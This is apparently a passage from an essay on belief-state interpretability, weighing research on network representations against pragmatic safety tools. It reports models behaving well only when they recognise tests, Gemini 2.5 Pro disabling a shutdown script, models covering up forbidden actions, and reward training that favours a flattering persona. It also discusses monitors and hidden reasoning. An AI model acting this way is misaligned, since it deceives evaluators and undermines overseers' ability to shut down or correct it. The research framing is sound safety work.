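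The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw fifteen pictures at a time and chose the ones they found interesting, and the software made mutated copies of the networks that generated them. This process produced a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

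The networks look very different inside. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

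Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents one idea several times in separate places, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. One of their language-model examples comes from GPT-3, an old model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the disorder could remain after the errors have gone, as it does in the skull.

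Kumar and colleagues also examined the principal components and changed the weights along random directions, and the disorder remained. They ran these checks because the order might exist in the trained network along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Researchers find belief geometries along such directions, in combinations of activations.

The skull is still a weak analogy for a language model, and Kumar and colleagues themselves describe Picbreeder as a toy domain. Their network only had to reproduce a single picture and was trained on every pixel of it, so it could succeed without learning the symmetry. A language model constantly processes sentences that weren't in its training data, so it benefits more from learning a rule it can reuse.

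### Is factoring an answer to fracture?

*Transformers learn factored representations* comes closest to a direct reply from belief-state researchers. The network it studied kept five hidden parts separate even though it had spare capacity, so conventional training doesn't always produce entanglement.

The experiments are less informative about fracture. Three of the five parts were Mess3 processes, and a network could learn one rule for updating beliefs about all three or learn the same rule separately for each. The belief geometry would look the same in either case, because it shows what the network represents at each moment, not how the network computes it. A collection of shortcuts could also produce the right geometry on familiar contexts and fail on others.

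The evidence comes from toy-scale experiments. The main networks had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and were trained on sequences of eight tokens. The researchers got similar results with larger residual streams and with sequences of up to 101 tokens, but all the data came from generators they built out of separate parts. They say only that the findings suggest simple structure may persist in models trained on complex data. Other researchers have found subspaces for different variables in pretrained language models, but those subspaces overlap.

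Work outside belief-state research offers a more optimistic picture of large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neural networks looked tangled mostly because of poor tools and fixable flaws in early architectures. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, about 90% of the neurons' responses have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Neurons that seem to mix topics have often expanded from one pattern to associated ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

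This is evidence against widespread entanglement at a scale that matters, though Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. It doesn't rule out fracture, because a model with one neuron for counting apples and another for counting bricks would have learned to count twice, even though each neuron would look clean. Clean neurons also might not combine into belief states.

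### Training for reward

Developers reward frontier models for good answers and for finishing tasks, and then use them as agents that run code, search the web and respond to the results. A theory of optimal prediction might describe only the first stage of their training.

In one idealised case, the theory survives almost intact. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards a model's replies but penalises it for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution gives a reply y the probability

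p′(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward playing the part of the evidence.

Suppose the original model writes as an honest persona 80% of the time and as a flatterer 20% of the time, and that flattering replies earn a reward of 1 and honest ones 0. The flatterer's share rises to 65% with a β of 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with a β of 0.1. Each persona would still write the same things, so the old belief geometry still applies and only the starting weights on the personas have changed.

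Real training may not reach this solution, and developers can weaken the penalty or omit it. The model may then behave in ways that were extremely rare in its original data, and describing this as a shift between familiar personas explains little.

Acting also puts different demands on a model than predicting does. The update rule extends easily to agents, since the matrix for each step can depend on the action as well as the observation. An agent with the correct belief state has all the information it needs to act as well as possible, but it may be able to act just as well with less. Suppose the penalty is 1 for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet. The agent should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, so it takes it at both 30% and 95%. If nothing else depends on the weather, reward alone doesn't favour keeping track of the difference between those two probabilities.

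A model is less likely to lose beliefs that affect its later choices. An agent that will get another forecast before it decides may need to keep track of whether it started from 30% or 95%. This is somewhat encouraging for safety, because people most want to read the beliefs that change what a model does. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test has to retain that suspicion in some form.

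Every small network in which researchers have found a known belief geometry was trained only on next-token prediction. Nobody appears to have trained one of these networks further with rewards and checked what happened to the geometry. Tsvilodub and colleagues come closest. Their models developed readable beliefs about a user's preferences after further training on flight recommendations, but that training taught them to imitate given answers, not to maximise a reward. A researcher could run the missing experiment with little compute by taking a transformer with the Mess3 fractal, rewarding it for naming the most likely hidden state, and checking whether the fractal survives in the earlier layers.

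### Tools that pay off sooner

A sceptic could accept the whole theory and still think researchers should work on something else. If powerful systems arrive within a few years, a method that won't be ready for a decade will come too late to affect how developers build or test them.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from problems that matter for safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

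Their motivating example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This simple method addressed one of the main problems people hope belief reading will solve, and it required no theory of what a belief is. However, it was only a partial fix, and a steering vector doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test.

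Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs shows the risk of doing research without such tests. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but had no way of knowing how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from trying to use SAEs. The researchers had expected classifiers built on SAEs to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. SAEs remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

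Some problems can be solved without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Most of the evidence for belief states comes from toy models and very small language models. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting exploratory work in "robustly useful settings", which resemble important features of future systems. They exclude both kinds of model because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. They think projects on such models can still be excellent, but expect a more convincing account of how the work will help.

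Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has shifted towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

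These investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, which is also what belief reading is meant to reveal. Anthropic has therefore changed its priorities without rejecting the goal. But other methods are further along, and the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already work on frontier models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

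### The case for basic science

The strongest response to the pragmatists is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will matter. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. The commenter thinks a field that considers only plans with a clear path to impact may stop trying to solve the problem and settle for small improvements. Others replied that small improvements account for most progress, and that they can substantially reduce risk even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles.

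Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They think undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they argue that more researchers should move towards practical work, because curiosity already attracts too many people to basic science. Lindsey also keeps the basic science of model cognition and generalisation among the Anthropic team's priorities. Simplex uses a small share of the field's resources, so its work could be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed.

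Basic theory may also last longer than tools built for today's models. Nanda and colleagues accept that someone who expects future AI to be very different from language models has more reason to favour foundational work, especially on ideas that have stayed relevant across architectures. Belief states may be one such idea, because researchers have found similar geometries in transformers and recurrent networks.

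*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a blog post, objects to requiring that interpretability methods beat methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Under that requirement, the work that survives will be whatever passes the test, whether or not it led to any understanding. The post argues that natural language autoencoders don't do well by either standard. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may describe thoughts that the model never had.

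Simplex's proposal to test interpretability tools on small networks could be useful even to a pragmatist. Google DeepMind's researchers could have checked, on a network with a known belief geometry, whether better reconstruction brought an SAE closer to the true structure, and might have learned sooner that it doesn't always do so. Levinson's results on a five-part toy generator show that such a test can also measure partial success. The researchers would still have needed trials on real models, because the disappointing results with unfamiliar data came from using SAEs on actual tasks.

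Nanda and colleagues also accept proxy tasks that measure understanding, such as making and testing a falsifiable prediction. Belief-state research is unusually well suited to this, because the theory predicts a specific geometry before anyone looks at the network. To meet the pragmatists' standard, its supporters would have to make such a prediction about a frontier model and show that it helps with a task that matters. They could, for example, test whether a graded reading of evaluation awareness predicts how the model behaves in real use better than an ordinary steering vector or probe does, a comparison nobody has published.
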